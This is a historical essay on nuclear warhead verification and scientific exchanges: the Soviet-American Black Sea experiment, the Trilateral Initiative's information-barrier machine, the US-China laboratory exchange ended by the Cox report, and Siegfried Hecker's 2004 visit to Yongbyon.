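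A Soviet helicopter carried a neutron detector that worked from much farther away. Plutonium-240, an impurity in weapons plutonium, gives off neutrons as its nuclei split spontaneously. Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, reported that about 30 metres from the missile, the detector counted 6.9 neutrons a second above background, well over the detection threshold of 2.5. At 76 metres it counted 2.9, against a threshold of 2.7. By the inverse-square rule, the signal should have fallen to about one neutron a second at that distance, so the second detection may have been partly due to chance.

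The Soviet Navy had already tried this system on NATO ships in 1978 and 1979. Among the ships inspected, Belyaev and colleagues named four American ones, including the aircraft carrier *America*. The Soviet scientists had revealed a method of spying on the US Navy in order to show that verification could work.

The *Slava* was an easy test because the launch tube was in the open and had no extra shielding, but two other Soviet detectors still failed to find the warhead. One, on a ship alongside, could not distinguish the warhead's radiation from that of the cruiser's steel, and the other, on shore, was too far away. A layer of tungsten inside the tube would have hidden the warhead from the germanium detector too, although inspectors could have found the tungsten by looking inside or by passing gamma rays through the tube. They could also use an active detector, which fires neutrons or gamma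 rays at an object and looks for the neutrons that uranium or plutonium gives off in response. Meduza's *The U.S. says Russia is building a nuclear weapon for space* (2026) describes this as more reliable than measuring the object's own radiation.

### What the gamma rays gave away

The Americans learned about the warhead's materials and construction as well as its presence. They found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors and does not occur in nature, so the Soviet Union must have enriched uranium recovered from reactor fuel. The plutonium was about 96 per cent plutonium-239, slightly purer than typical American weapons plutonium. Low-energy gamma rays from the uranium reached the detector, so there was almost no heavy metal outside the uranium.

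To test whether the measurements revealed the design, Fetter and colleagues built mathematical models of the warhead and adjusted them to fit the data. They could rule out an arrangement in which a shell of uranium directly surrounded the plutonium. But many versions of another arrangement fitted equally well, because a change in the thickness of one layer could make up for a change in another. The plutonium could have weighed anything from 3 to 6 kilograms. They concluded that measurements from a few positions, lasting less than an hour, could not reveal sensitive details.

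The Russian weapons laboratories disputed this, according to Cochran. He also heard that scientists at Livermore had searched a library of American warhead designs for the one that best matched the *Slava* data, and had identified the warhead as a particular kind of two-stage weapon. Cochran thought this did the Soviet Union no harm, and his account of Livermore's work is second-hand, but it points to a weakness in the published argument. Fetter's team had asked what someone could work out from the measurements alone. A rival nuclear power already knows a great deal about warheads, so the Russian laboratories had good reason to be cautious.

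In case they were wrong, Fetter and colleagues had suggested building a detector that would record only a few narrow bands of energy, enough to show whether uranium and plutonium were present. Later designers took this idea much further.

The experiment did not lead to inspections at sea. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote to Cochran that nobody had yet found an effective way to verify limits on naval weapons. Less than two years later President Bush and Gorbachev each promised to take tactical nuclear weapons off their surface ships anyway, with no arrangement for checking. Officials in Washington remained wary of joint work on warheads. Cochran and Paine (1992) told a Senate committee that until December 1991 the Department of Energy had tried to keep its laboratory experts away from unofficial workshops with Soviet scientists on the subject.

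### The Trilateral Initiative

By 1996 both governments had far more weapons plutonium than they needed, and each had offered to let the IAEA verify some of the surplus. That year Mikhailov, still Russia's minister of atomic energy, launched the Trilateral Initiative with the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix. A joint working group was to find out how the agency could inspect plutonium from dismantled warheads. Each government would choose what to submit but could never take it back for weapons.

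The working group concentrated on plutonium that was still secret, including intact warhead parts. Waiting until the owners had melted the plutonium down would have been simplest, because its shape would no longer have revealed anything secret, but it would also have been slow and expensive. In 2000 the two countries agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes each, which they expected to take about 20 years.

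The experts went through every method the IAEA used to measure plutonium and concluded that each could reveal weapons secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided to use standard detectors but hide the readings behind an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that would let out only an agreed yes or no. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the system they designed, known as the AVNG. A measurement would go like this:

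1. The host puts a closed container into a shielded enclosure with two instruments, a germanium detector and a neutron counter.
2. The germanium detector records the gamma rays. A computer checks for plutonium and works out the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
3. The neutron counter records how often neutrons arrive in groups. A plutonium-240 nucleus usually releases several when it splits, so the groups show how much plutonium-240 is in the container.
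4. The computer combines the two results to calculate the total mass of plutonium.
5. It then applies three tests: whether there is any plutonium, whether the ratio is below 0.1, and whether the mass is above an agreed threshold.
6. An indicator outside the barrier shows whether the object has passed, and the readings stay inside.

Suppose the neutrons indicate 160 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays show that this isotope makes up 4 per cent of the plutonium, as on the *Slava*. The object then contains 4 kilograms of plutonium (160 ÷ 0.04). The ratio is about 0.04 (4 ÷ 96), so the object passes the second test easily. If the threshold were 2 kilograms, it would pass the third as well, and the inspector would learn only that there were more than 2 kilograms. In late 2001 the parties had not yet agreed on a real threshold, which they expected to depend on the material at each site.

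These tests cannot prove that an object came from a warhead, because any piece of weapons plutonium of the right purity and weight would pass. This mattered less for the Trilateral Initiative than it would for a treaty that counted warheads. The Initiative mainly aimed to keep plutonium from going back into weapons, and a fake part made of real weapons plutonium would still use up plutonium that could have gone into weapons.

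### Each side's reason to distrust the box

The host must certify that the machine cannot leak secrets, while the inspector must authenticate the same machine, which means checking that its answers are true and that it has no hidden functions. Luke (2010), a Livermore scientist, explained in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* that a host cares first about protecting its secrets and second about showing that it has kept its promises. The inspector's priorities are reversed, and they would be reversed with an AI verifier that had to examine secret records too.

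The host had an advantage in this conflict because it would supply the equipment. Shea wrote that manufacturers in the country under inspection would have to make every instrument and its security officials would have to approve it. Luke thought this unavoidable even when both sides had designed the instrument, since the host had to meet its own safety and security rules. But a host that builds the machine could secretly make it give a positive result whatever is in the container. Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

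Protecting the secrets also made the machine harder to check. An IAEA inspector can normally look at an instrument's readings to see whether it is faulty and why. With the barrier in place, he would learn only whether it was working. American experts built two prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, and both had intermittent faults that appeared only when the barrier was on. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because they could not see diagnostic information. One possible solution was to let only the host read the error codes. Inspectors would then need assurance that the host was not tampering with the machine while reading them, so the engineers proposed a further one-way barrier around the error display.

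### What the engineers tried

They began by making the machine as simple as possible. The specifications called for computers that had no hard drives and ran software from chips that nobody could rewrite. The machine would keep secret readings only in memory that lost its contents when the power went off, and a separate watchdog circuit would cut the power if anyone opened the enclosure. The operator could only press a few buttons. Simple equipment suited both sides because it had fewer places to store a secret or hide a trick. The designers achieved only some of this simplicity. Smith and MacArthur (2019), in *AVNG*, note that the system Russia eventually built relied more on software to protect information than earlier American ones had.

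The designers also gave the machine two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure plutonium that was not secret and see all the readings. In secure mode, they saw only the yes-or-no result. The security circuits were separate from the measuring equipment, so the detectors and computers received no signal indicating which mode was on. A machine that worked correctly in open mode should therefore have worked the same way in secure mode. This was a good safeguard against a machine that worked correctly only during tests, as long as the inspector could confirm that the circuits and equipment were separate.

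Another check was to measure objects with known properties, some of which should pass and some fail. But the host would supply these as well, and they could not closely resemble the secret objects. In 2001 American laboratories were therefore developing an electronic simulator that imitated the pulses from a radiation detector, which would let an inspector test the electronics without relying on the host's plutonium.

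Random selection offers a more direct check on the hardware. The host builds several identical machines, and the inspector picks one to use and another to take apart. If the host has rigged five of ten machines, the cheating succeeds only if the inspector uses a rigged machine and takes apart an honest one, which has a chance of 5/10 × 5/9, or about 28 per cent. Rigging more or fewer machines would lower that chance. This assumes that the inspector can recognise a rigged machine when he takes it apart. The machine he examines must also never have measured anything secret, or the host would not let him take it away. Los Alamos scientists were still writing about random selection in 2010, according to a bibliography from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The method needs several finished machines, but the AVNG project produced only a prototype.

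Joint design made the most progress. The Sarov laboratory built the AVNG with American money and help from Los Alamos and Livermore, and demonstrated it in 2009. In the early years the experts met twice a year and held monthly conference calls. Luke thought they needed some trust to work together at all, though perhaps only confidence that everyone wanted to finish the machine. He considered the project proof that adversaries could design such a system together.

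It did not prove that the inspecting side could authenticate the result. The Americans had insisted on joint measurements of plutonium samples from Russia. Luke said the measurements gave them some confidence but were not an ideal solution. Eight years after the Trilateral Initiative ended, he described authentication as a continuing research question.

### Why no inspections followed

In September 2001 the American energy secretary, his Russian counterpart and the head of the IAEA promised to complete an agreement and arranged to meet again a year later. By the IAEA's General Conference in 2002, new administrations in both countries had decided to end the Initiative. They declared it a success and said that each state could now negotiate its own agreement with the agency. Neither country did so, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), an account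 of a seminar with Shea and the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood.

Shea and Rockwood regretted this as a lost opportunity and believed that the technical difficulties could be overcome. Both had worked on the Initiative, so they had reason to be optimistic about it. Authentication was a serious unsolved problem, but it probably wasn't what stopped the inspections. Russian and American scientists worked on the machine for another seven years, but their governments never opened the negotiations in which they would have had to decide whether it was good enough. The governments also hadn't settled who would pay for the inspections. Neither was legally obliged to continue, and by 2001 several of the ministers responsible for the Initiative had left office.

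Some American officials also doubted that it was worth verifying the destruction of warheads, because an inspector who is sure that one warhead is gone still doesn't know how many others the country has hidden. A Department of Energy study had raised this objection, since the United States was uncertain about the size of the Soviet stockpile. Fetter had worked out a partial answer. Neutrons in a reactor gradually change trace elements in its graphite, so a sample shows roughly how much plutonium the reactor has made over its lifetime. Inspectors could compare that total with what the country declared. An American laboratory confirmed that the method was accurate, but von Hippel and colleagues noted in July 2026 that no arms control agreement had yet used it.

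### Comparing warheads without a computer

Fetter preferred to compare each object with a template, a measurement of a warhead that inspectors already believe to be real. A match would be much stronger evidence than passing three simple tests. But a template contains a lot of design information, so the two sides again need an information barrier they both trust.

In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a way to make this comparison without electronics processing the secret data. Neutrons pass through the object and leave counts in a set of detectors behind it. Suppose a real warhead would leave *n* counts in a particular detector. Before the measurement, the host secretly loads that detector with *N* − *n* counts, where *N* is a number both sides have agreed on. A matching object then brings every detector to about *N*, which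 the inspector already knew, so he learns only that the object matches. If an object leaves a different number of counts, *m*, the total is *N* − *n* + *m*, and its difference from *N* shows that the object doesn't match.

The host could try to load the detectors with false counts that would let a fake pass. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set to use on the template warhead and which on the object he is checking. A host that has loaded one set for a fake has at best an even chance of going undetected. After five independent rounds, that chance falls to 1 in 32. The inspector still needs a good reason to believe that the template warhead is real, which he might get by choosing it himself from a deployed missile.

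A Princeton-led team tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes, using detectors that record neutrons as bubbles in a gel. It is unconfirmed whether anyone has since tried it on a real warhead. With New START gone, the United States and Russia have no treaty under which they could use it.

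## American and Chinese weapons laboratories, 1994–1999

Senior figures from China's nuclear weapons programme toured the three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, in February 1994, four months before Los Alamos signed its first contracts to protect plutonium at Sarov. Hecker hoped the visit would lead to the kind of cooperation he was building with Russia. A much smaller exchange followed, and it ended in early 1999, after a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

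### Visitors with two purposes

The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai who first visited Los Alamos in 1978. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) recounts how Yang got Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, into China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982. Agnew picked up rock samples and took them home for Los Alamos to analyse.

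Five more Americans visited Lop Nur in 1990, and three of them worked in intelligence, which their hosts apparently knew. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the rock and tunnel depths later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese tests. Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* describes five Chinese visitors who came to a physics conference in Albuquerque in 1989 and seemed to be cheerful academic tourists. They turned out to be leading weapons scientists, but the man who met their plane was the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos. Both countries were therefore using scientific visits to study each other's weapons programmes well before the formal exchange began.

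### What the scientists could discuss

Hecker went to China twice in 1994, mainly to find out whether its nuclear material was as vulnerable to theft as Russia's. Yang advised him to come either as a scientist and deal with the weapons laboratory, or as an official and deal with the military commission above it, with "no mixing". In October Hecker visited the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, at Mianyang in Sichuan. He found the scientists there candid and curious, but he did not know that they were testing a nuclear device at Lop Nur that same week.

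The academy gave him a list of possible subjects that included lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Hecker wanted to start with basic science, as Los Alamos had done at Sarov, but the State Department confined the exchange to arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1995 a group drawn from six government bodies approved four subjects:

- protecting and accounting for nuclear material;
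- monitoring technology;
- atmospheric science useful for detecting nuclear activity;
- technical questions about verifying a total test ban.

It later added export controls. This was the mixing Yang had warned against, although both sides still called the exchange unofficial.

American scientists travelled to China as a group with their own interpreters, and even those who knew Chinese had to speak English. Counterintelligence officers briefed them before each trip and questioned them afterwards. Chinese visitors to the American laboratories stayed out of the areas where staff did secret work, except for courtesy calls on the director. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), published at Stanford University as a critique of Cox's findings, describes these controls.

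The exchange made some progress within these limits. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a workshop on export controls in Beijing in August 1997. Eighteen of the academy's scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. One of the academy's representatives concluded that because its staff knew which technologies were critical, "the government has to listen to us". Prindle managed the China projects at Sandia and naturally thought well of them, but the Americans had hoped for this sort of influence.

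The Chinese also turned down proposals. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries record mining blasts, so that seismologists monitoring a test ban could recognise such blasts. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had conducted China's nuclear tests, refused because it feared that the recordings would help outsiders work out the yields of past tests. The Kazakhstan recordings had shown that this fear was reasonable.

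The largest project was a demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, which opened on 21 July 1998 at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, about 45 kilometres from Beijing. (Hecker dates it to June, but the accounts from 1998 and 1999 give July.) The Chinese supplied a vault-like room, the nuclear material and the instruments to measure it. The Americans supplied sensors, accounting software and a computer that controlled entry and displayed alarms. Because the institute was civilian, the demonstration did not directly protect the material in the weapons complex.

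By the end of the year the two sides were planning to try one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant and to rehearse a test-ban inspection on paper. They also planned seismic work with the institute that had refused it in 1996.

### What Cox alleged and what investigators established

In 1995 an informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with a secret Chinese document containing information about the W88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. The Department of Energy suspected that the information had come from its weapons laboratories. The House of Representatives set up Cox's committee in June 1998 to investigate satellite launches in China. The committee began investigating the laboratories that October and finished its secret report on 3 January 1999.

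The Cox committee alleged that China had stolen design information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that this put its design knowledge on a par with America's. It also said that security at the laboratories did not meet even minimal standards. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats all approved the report, according to Arms Control Today's *The Cox Report*. But one of the Democrats, John Spratt, strongly criticised it when the public version came out on 25 May.

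Part of this was true. In April 1999 an independent panel led by retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence agencies' assessment of the damage. It concluded that China had obtained secret weapons information by spying, including at least basic design information on the W88, and that this information had probably sped up China's work. But the agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they could not tell how much of its progress came from spying and how much from published material, scientific contacts and its own research. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones.

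No investigation showed who had leaked the W88 information. On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported that suspicion had fallen on a Chinese American scientist at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed him, and officials identified him as Wen Ho Lee. Nine months later prosecutors charged him with moving large amounts of restricted information to an insecure computer. They did not charge him with espionage or with giving anything to China, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement without bail. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge released him with an apology. The newspaper later admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker, who had been Lee's director until 1997, still considers the security violations egregious but says nobody has proved the accusations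 of Chinese spying at Los Alamos.

Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, made the main technical criticisms of the committee in Johnston and colleagues. He argued that the W88 information could have come from many places, because the armed forces and their contractors held it as well as the laboratories did. The Chinese warhead that supposedly resembled the W88 was believed to be larger and was not a copy. China had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and without further tests it would find it extremely difficult to deploy a new design, even with stolen computer codes. The committee also wrongly said that the United States had never deployed a neutron bomb, when it had deployed three kinds.

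Another contributor found that only 35 of the report's roughly 900 pages and 13 of its 1,886 references dealt with nuclear weapons. The critics had their own loyalties, since their editor was a former director of Livermore and Panofsky had officially advised the Chinese government on a particle collider, as Wang notes in *Controlled Exchanges*. But the intelligence agencies' more cautious conclusions support the critics' central point, that the committee claimed more than the evidence showed.

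### Whether the exchange was a security risk

The committee argued that the exchange's visits let Chinese weapons scientists meet Americans outside the official sessions and identify people worth targeting. This objection did not depend on Lee's guilt. In the same passage, quoted in *The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999), the committee added that the government had never properly weighed the exchange's risks against its benefits.

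The worry was reasonable, and Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs there, listed the targeting of experts among the dangers the organisers had recognised from the start. Rules about which subjects may be discussed cannot stop a visitor from learning who works on what. Scientists may also disclose too much when they travel. Peter Lee, a laser specialist who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted revealing sensitive information on trips to China in 1985 and 1997, though his Chinese hosts said that his lectures covered only published work. A separate presidential panel under the former senator Warren Rudman found that the Department of Energy had a dismal record of resisting security measures, but also complained that "possible damage has been minted as probable disaster".

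Hecker believes the Chinese wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets, and that the academy later rebuilt itself along American lines. If so, lawful contact can strengthen a rival's weapons programme without anybody leaking anything. But China probably learned far more about how American laboratories worked from its thousands of students at American universities, and from the scientists who returned from them, than from a few workshops on accounting and export controls.

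Nobody has produced evidence that the 1990s exchange leaked secrets. It cannot have been the source of the W88 document, which reached the CIA in 1995, because the workshops began only in 1996. Earlier visits are harder to rule out as the source. The exchange seems to have been mostly a casualty of a scandal that began elsewhere. Its defenders would go too far in calling the scandal unrelated, though, because the accusation concerned the same American laboratories and the Chinese academy was the obvious beneficiary of any theft.

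The Chinese side pulled back first. In February 1999, after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, the test institute postponed the seismic work. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, cancelled plans to attend a meeting at Sandia, saying a Chinese official's presence would inflame passions further. Beijing then cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories. Jeremiah's panel had urged the American government to assess the value of scientific contacts as well as their dangers, but by then American agencies and Congress were strongly discouraging such contacts.

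### Why the Russian programme survived

The scandal also made work with Russia harder, but that programme continued for another 15 years. The two differed in several ways that probably mattered:

| | Russian programme | Chinese programme |
|---|---|---|
| Experience by early 1999 | Seven years of laboratory cooperation, after the joint test measurements of 1988 | Five years after the first 1994 visit, but only about two years of joint projects |
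| Money | $481 million for securing nuclear material by early 2000, some of it paid to Russian institutes | At most about six full-time American scientists a year; each side paid its own costs |
| Political protection | Mikhailov in Moscow; a programme that Congress itself had created | No agreement between the governments; Charles Curtis, its main supporter in Washington, left in 1997 |
| What each side needed | Russia needed money; the United States wanted to prevent theft | China wanted better basic science; the United States wanted help with a test ban and tighter Chinese export controls |

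The difference in needs between the Russian and Chinese programs seems the most important. If the Russian work had stopped in 1999, hundreds of buildings would have been left without modern security, and Russian scientists would have lost income. Stopping the Chinese work did little immediate harm to either government. China had already signed the test ban, which had been one of the main American aims, and the permitted subjects were marginal to China's weapons academy. Hu Side, the academy's director when Hecker visited, later told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related matters.

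Hecker regrets that the restrictions kept the laboratories from building closer ties through physics, as they had in Russia. More physics might have given the academy a stronger reason to continue. But joint work on shock waves or laser fusion, which are closer to weapons research than accounting is, would have been far harder to defend against the Cox committee. China was also behind the United States in weapons science, with about 45 nuclear tests to America's 1,054, so critics could easily suspect that it had more to gain. The comparison with Russia is limited, because the committee had accused China, not Russia, of theft.

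### What survived

When Hecker stopped in Beijing in January 2004, on his way home from North Korea, Hu said he wanted to resume work with the American laboratories. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, required a letter from a senior American official stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American weapons complex, could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Obama administration would not put both points in writing either.

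The wording mattered because the accusations had damaged the reputations of the academy's scientists in China. Hecker heard that many ordinary Chinese, including some of the scientists' friends and relatives, believed the scientists had succeeded by stealing. In September 1999 the government honoured 23 weapons and space scientists in the Great Hall of the People. The official occasion was the approaching fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic, but Hecker's Chinese colleagues told him that such honours were also meant to repair the scientists' reputations.

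Civilian cooperation recovered better. In October 2005 Brooks attended an American demonstration of nuclear security equipment for China's power industry. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *U.S. Officials Conduct Security Demonstration for Chinese Nuclear Power Industry* (2005), he called it the first such event the US government had held anywhere, though the laboratories had done something similar near Beijing seven years earlier. Before the 2008 Olympics the two countries improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material, and a jointly planned nuclear security training centre opened in Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes some of this knowledge reached the weapons complex through China's civilian institutes, but Americans could no longer visit the complex to check.

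The academy's scientists also kept meeting Americans who did not represent the weapons laboratories. They attended arms control conferences in China and long-running talks with the US National Academy of Sciences. After Hecker moved to Stanford in 2005, he organised workshops with them on nuclear terrorism and North Korea. China restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013, so most of the workshops took place at Stanford's centre in Beijing, and the pandemic later interrupted them. The academy also continued its cooperation with Russian weapons laboratories, which had begun in the early 1990s.

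In July 2026 Hecker described American–Chinese military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters as "essentially nonexistent" and unofficial dialogue as limited. He saw little political support in the United States for more of either. A recent congressional report had accused the Department of Energy of letting research collaborations strengthen China's military, and he thought it sounded much like the Cox report. It is unconfirmed whether any weapons scientists from the two countries met in 2025 or 2026.

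## Siegfried Hecker's visits to Yongbyon, 2004–2010

In Russia and China, Hecker had visited weapons laboratories that wanted to work with his own. North Korea did not offer joint work, but it let him see some of its nuclear plants. He went there seven times between January 2004 and November 2010, and on four of those trips his hosts took him to Yongbyon, about 100 kilometres north of Pyongyang. On the first visit they tried to convince him that they had plutonium for bombs and flatly denied having any means of enriching uranium, but on the last they showed him 2,000 centrifuges for enriching it.

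### How Hecker got in

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and believed that it had admitted this. The United States and its partners then stopped supplying North Korea with fuel oil under the Agreed Framework, the 1994 deal that froze its plutonium programme. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors that December, withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and restarted its reactor the next month.

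U.S. officials worried most about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The rods had sat in a pool at Yongbyon since 1994, under the inspectors' seals and cameras, and held an estimated 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed them all, but no outsider had seen the site since the inspectors left.

John Lewis, a Stanford scholar, had visited North Korea about ten times since 1987 and had the contacts to get in. He was there in August 2003, shortly before six governments met in Beijing to discuss the nuclear crisis, and officials invited him back. When they suggested that he might see Yongbyon, he asked Hecker, whom he had known for about 15 years, to come along as the scientist. Hecker knew plutonium, but he told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that he was only a "1-month expert" on North Korea.

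During that month he read a book on the North Korean programme by David Albright and Kevin O'Neill, and a report by the American team that had packed the fuel rods into steel canisters in the 1990s. He therefore knew what the pool should look like before he reached it. He also wrote Lewis a confidential memo on the coming discussions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

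Kim Gye Gwan, the vice foreign minister, told the delegation that "Hecker's presence will allow us to tell you everything" and that the Americans could draw their own conclusions. Unlike a diplomat, who could only have repeated what the engineers told him, Hecker could ask questions that might expose a bluff. According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *North Korea* (2004), the report by the two Senate aides on the trip, Kim also contrasted his country, which claimed to have weapons of mass destruction, with Libya and Iran, which denied having them.

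The aides acknowledged that they relied on Hecker's findings and made no technical assessment of their own, because he was the only one of the five Americans who went to Yongbyon who understood the science in detail.

### The fuel pool and the reprocessing plant

On 8 January 2004 the building that housed the pool was unheated, and there was a thin sheet of ice on the water. Hecker could see that the metal frames that had locked the canisters in place were gone. The pool had once held 400 canisters of 20 rods each. Many were now missing and others were open, but some were still closed. Hecker picked one of the closed canisters at random, and when his hosts opened it underwater and shone a light inside, it was empty.

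Opening one canister at random is a good test for a crude bluff but a much weaker one for a partial bluff. If half of the closed canisters had still held fuel, Hecker would have had an even chance of finding it. If one in ten had, he would have had a 90 per cent chance of picking an empty canister, and even with ten picks, about a 35 per cent chance that all were empty. He also looked around the back of the pool and found nothing that suggested hidden rods. He told the senators that a few broken pieces might remain at the bottom, but that for all practical purposes the fuel was gone.

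The North Koreans could have moved the rods into storage instead of reprocessing them, but Hecker thought this made little sense because it would have been dangerous. His hosts said about half of the canisters had leaked, and the rods' magnesium casing corrodes in water. He asked to see the building where spent fuel enters the reprocessing plant, but they said it was not available because nobody was working there.

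No American had ever been inside the reprocessing plant itself. The engineers gave Hecker figures he could check against each other. They said the plant could process 110 tonnes of spent fuel a year in normal operation. At that rate, the 50 tonnes from the pool would take about five and a half months (50 ÷ 110 × 12). They said they had processed it between mid-January and the end of June 2003, which is five and a half months.

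The engineers would have known these figures whether or not they had run the plant that spring, so Hecker concluded only that they were able to do what they claimed. They may have revealed more than they intended when they said that they had needed only three months to install and prepare the equipment for turning plutonium into metal. Hecker took this as a sign that they had made plutonium metal earlier, probably before inspections began in 1992. He doubted their claim to have turned all the new plutonium into metal, because plutonium metal corrodes quickly in damp air and he had heard that summers at Yongbyon were extremely humid.

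### Two hundred grams in a jar

When Hecker said he still had no proof of reprocessing, his hosts offered to show him the product. They brought a red metal box into a conference room. Inside it, a white wooden box held two sealed glass jars. One contained 150 grams of green powder, which they said was plutonium oxalate, an intermediate product. The other held what they said was 200 grams of plutonium metal, shaped like a thin-walled funnel and left over from a recent casting.

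Hecker asked about the metal's density, and they told him it was 15 to 16 grams per cubic centimetre. The director added that the metal was an alloy. This was a good answer because pure plutonium is brittle and has a density of almost 20 at room temperature, but adding about 1 per cent of gallium or aluminium keeps it in a less dense form that is easier to shape.

At the stated density of 15 to 16 grams per cubic centimetre, 200 grams of metal takes up 12.5 to 13.3 cubic centimetres. Hecker estimated that the funnel was about 1.5 inches high, 2 inches across the base and 1 inch across the top, with walls an eighth of an inch thick. A funnel of that size contains roughly 14 cubic centimetres of metal, which is a close match for measurements made by eye.

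However, the figure of 200 grams came from the hosts. Hecker had no scales and could only feel the weight of the jar in his gloved hand. A lead funnel of the same size would weigh about 160 grams, and a person could easily miss a 40-gram difference in a thick-walled glass jar, so the weight alone couldn't rule out lead.

The jar was also slightly warm, although everything else in the building was cold. Plutonium heats itself as it decays. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in bombs, gives off about 1.9 watts per kilogram, and plutonium-240 about 7. If 5 per cent of the sample was plutonium-240, 200 grams would produce a little over 0.4 watts (0.2 × (0.95 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 7)), much less than a small torch bulb uses. When Hecker remarked that the jar was not very warm, the director said the plutonium contained little plutonium-240. That was the right explanation, though somebody could also have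 warmed the jar beforehand.

The Geiger counter added only a little evidence. A technician had brought it to check Hecker's gloves for contamination, and it went off near the jar. It quieted when the technician's colleagues took the jars away, which showed that something in the box was radioactive but did not identify the material.

North Korea could have faked any one of these signs. Faking them all at once, along with the right colour and surface, would have been harder, but its reactor and reprocessing plant gave it plenty of other radioactive material to use. The conversation was probably better evidence than the jar. The engineers correctly answered unscripted questions about density, alloys and heat in front of Hecker, who would have noticed a mistake, so they had almost certainly worked with plutonium, whatever was in the jar.

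Hecker also wanted to know when the North Koreans had made the plutonium, since it could have been left over from before the 1994 freeze. The director himself said the way to tell was to compare the amounts of americium and plutonium-241. Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, and reprocessing removes the americium, so the ratio shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Plutonium separated six months earlier would contain about 2.5 per cent as much americium as plutonium-241. In plutonium from 1990, when North Korea first tested the plant, the amounts would have been almost equal by 2004. Any good laboratory could have told the two apart, but Hecker had nothing to measure them with.

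### What he would not conclude

The hosts kept telling Hecker that they had now shown him their "deterrent". He answered that a deterrent needs at least plutonium metal, a nuclear device made from it, and a way to deliver the device. They had made a good case for the metal. When they suggested that the skill of the people at Yongbyon should convince him about the device too, he disagreed. He had seen good reactor physics and chemical engineering, but building a bomb also takes expertise in high explosives and a lot of computation. He asked to meet someone who could discuss these subjects. By dinner his hosts had told him there wasn't enough time.

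At that dinner, Hecker told Kim his conclusions so that there would be "no surprises" when he repeated them in Washington. He also warned that he might refine them after talking to colleagues. At Geneva in 1959, Soviet officials had treated new American data as an attempt to go back on an agreement. Hecker's warning made it harder for the North Koreans to accuse him of doing the same.

The North Koreans still used the visit for their own purposes. Kerr reports in *U.S. Delegation Visits North Korea* that on 10 January, a day after Hecker explained that he had not seen a deterrent, the Foreign Ministry announced that officials had shown the delegation North Korea's "nuclear deterrent".

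### How Washington received him

Hecker briefed the senators in a closed session on 20 January and testified in public the next day. Joseph Biden said colleagues from both parties considered the closed session one of the most informative meetings the committee had ever held. Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman, praised Hecker as a good teacher as well as an observer and approved of his scepticism about the deterrent.

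Nobody challenged Hecker's facts, but the senators disagreed about what to do. Biden complained that the administration had barely tried to negotiate. At the last round of talks, he said, American and North Korean officials had spent a total of 40 minutes in direct discussion, less than the delegation had managed on its own. Sam Brownback, a Republican from Kansas, thought the testimony was very good but left "a number of holes". He cited a senior defector who said that North Korea had kept trying to obtain plutonium abroad after the 1994 deal, and he opposed any aid beyond food unless an agreement also covered human rights.

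Newspaper readers could have concluded that Hecker had learned less than he had. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Limited Nuclear Survey* opened with his statement that he had not seen enough to judge the country's weapons capability. That was accurate, but he had also warned the senators not to assume that North Korea could not build a primitive bomb. Hecker (2004) went further in *Visit to Yongbyon Nuclear Facilities in North Korea*, a talk in Honolulu that February, saying that North Korea had "most likely" extracted the plutonium from the rods and that one had to assume it could make at least a primitive device.

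North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, with at best partial success. This supported both Hecker's warning and his refusal in January 2004 to say more than he knew. By 2010 he was describing the metal in the jar as plutonium from the 8,000 rods, without his earlier doubts. The test made this description much more likely to be correct, but no outsider has measured the sample.

### Back to a site under supervision

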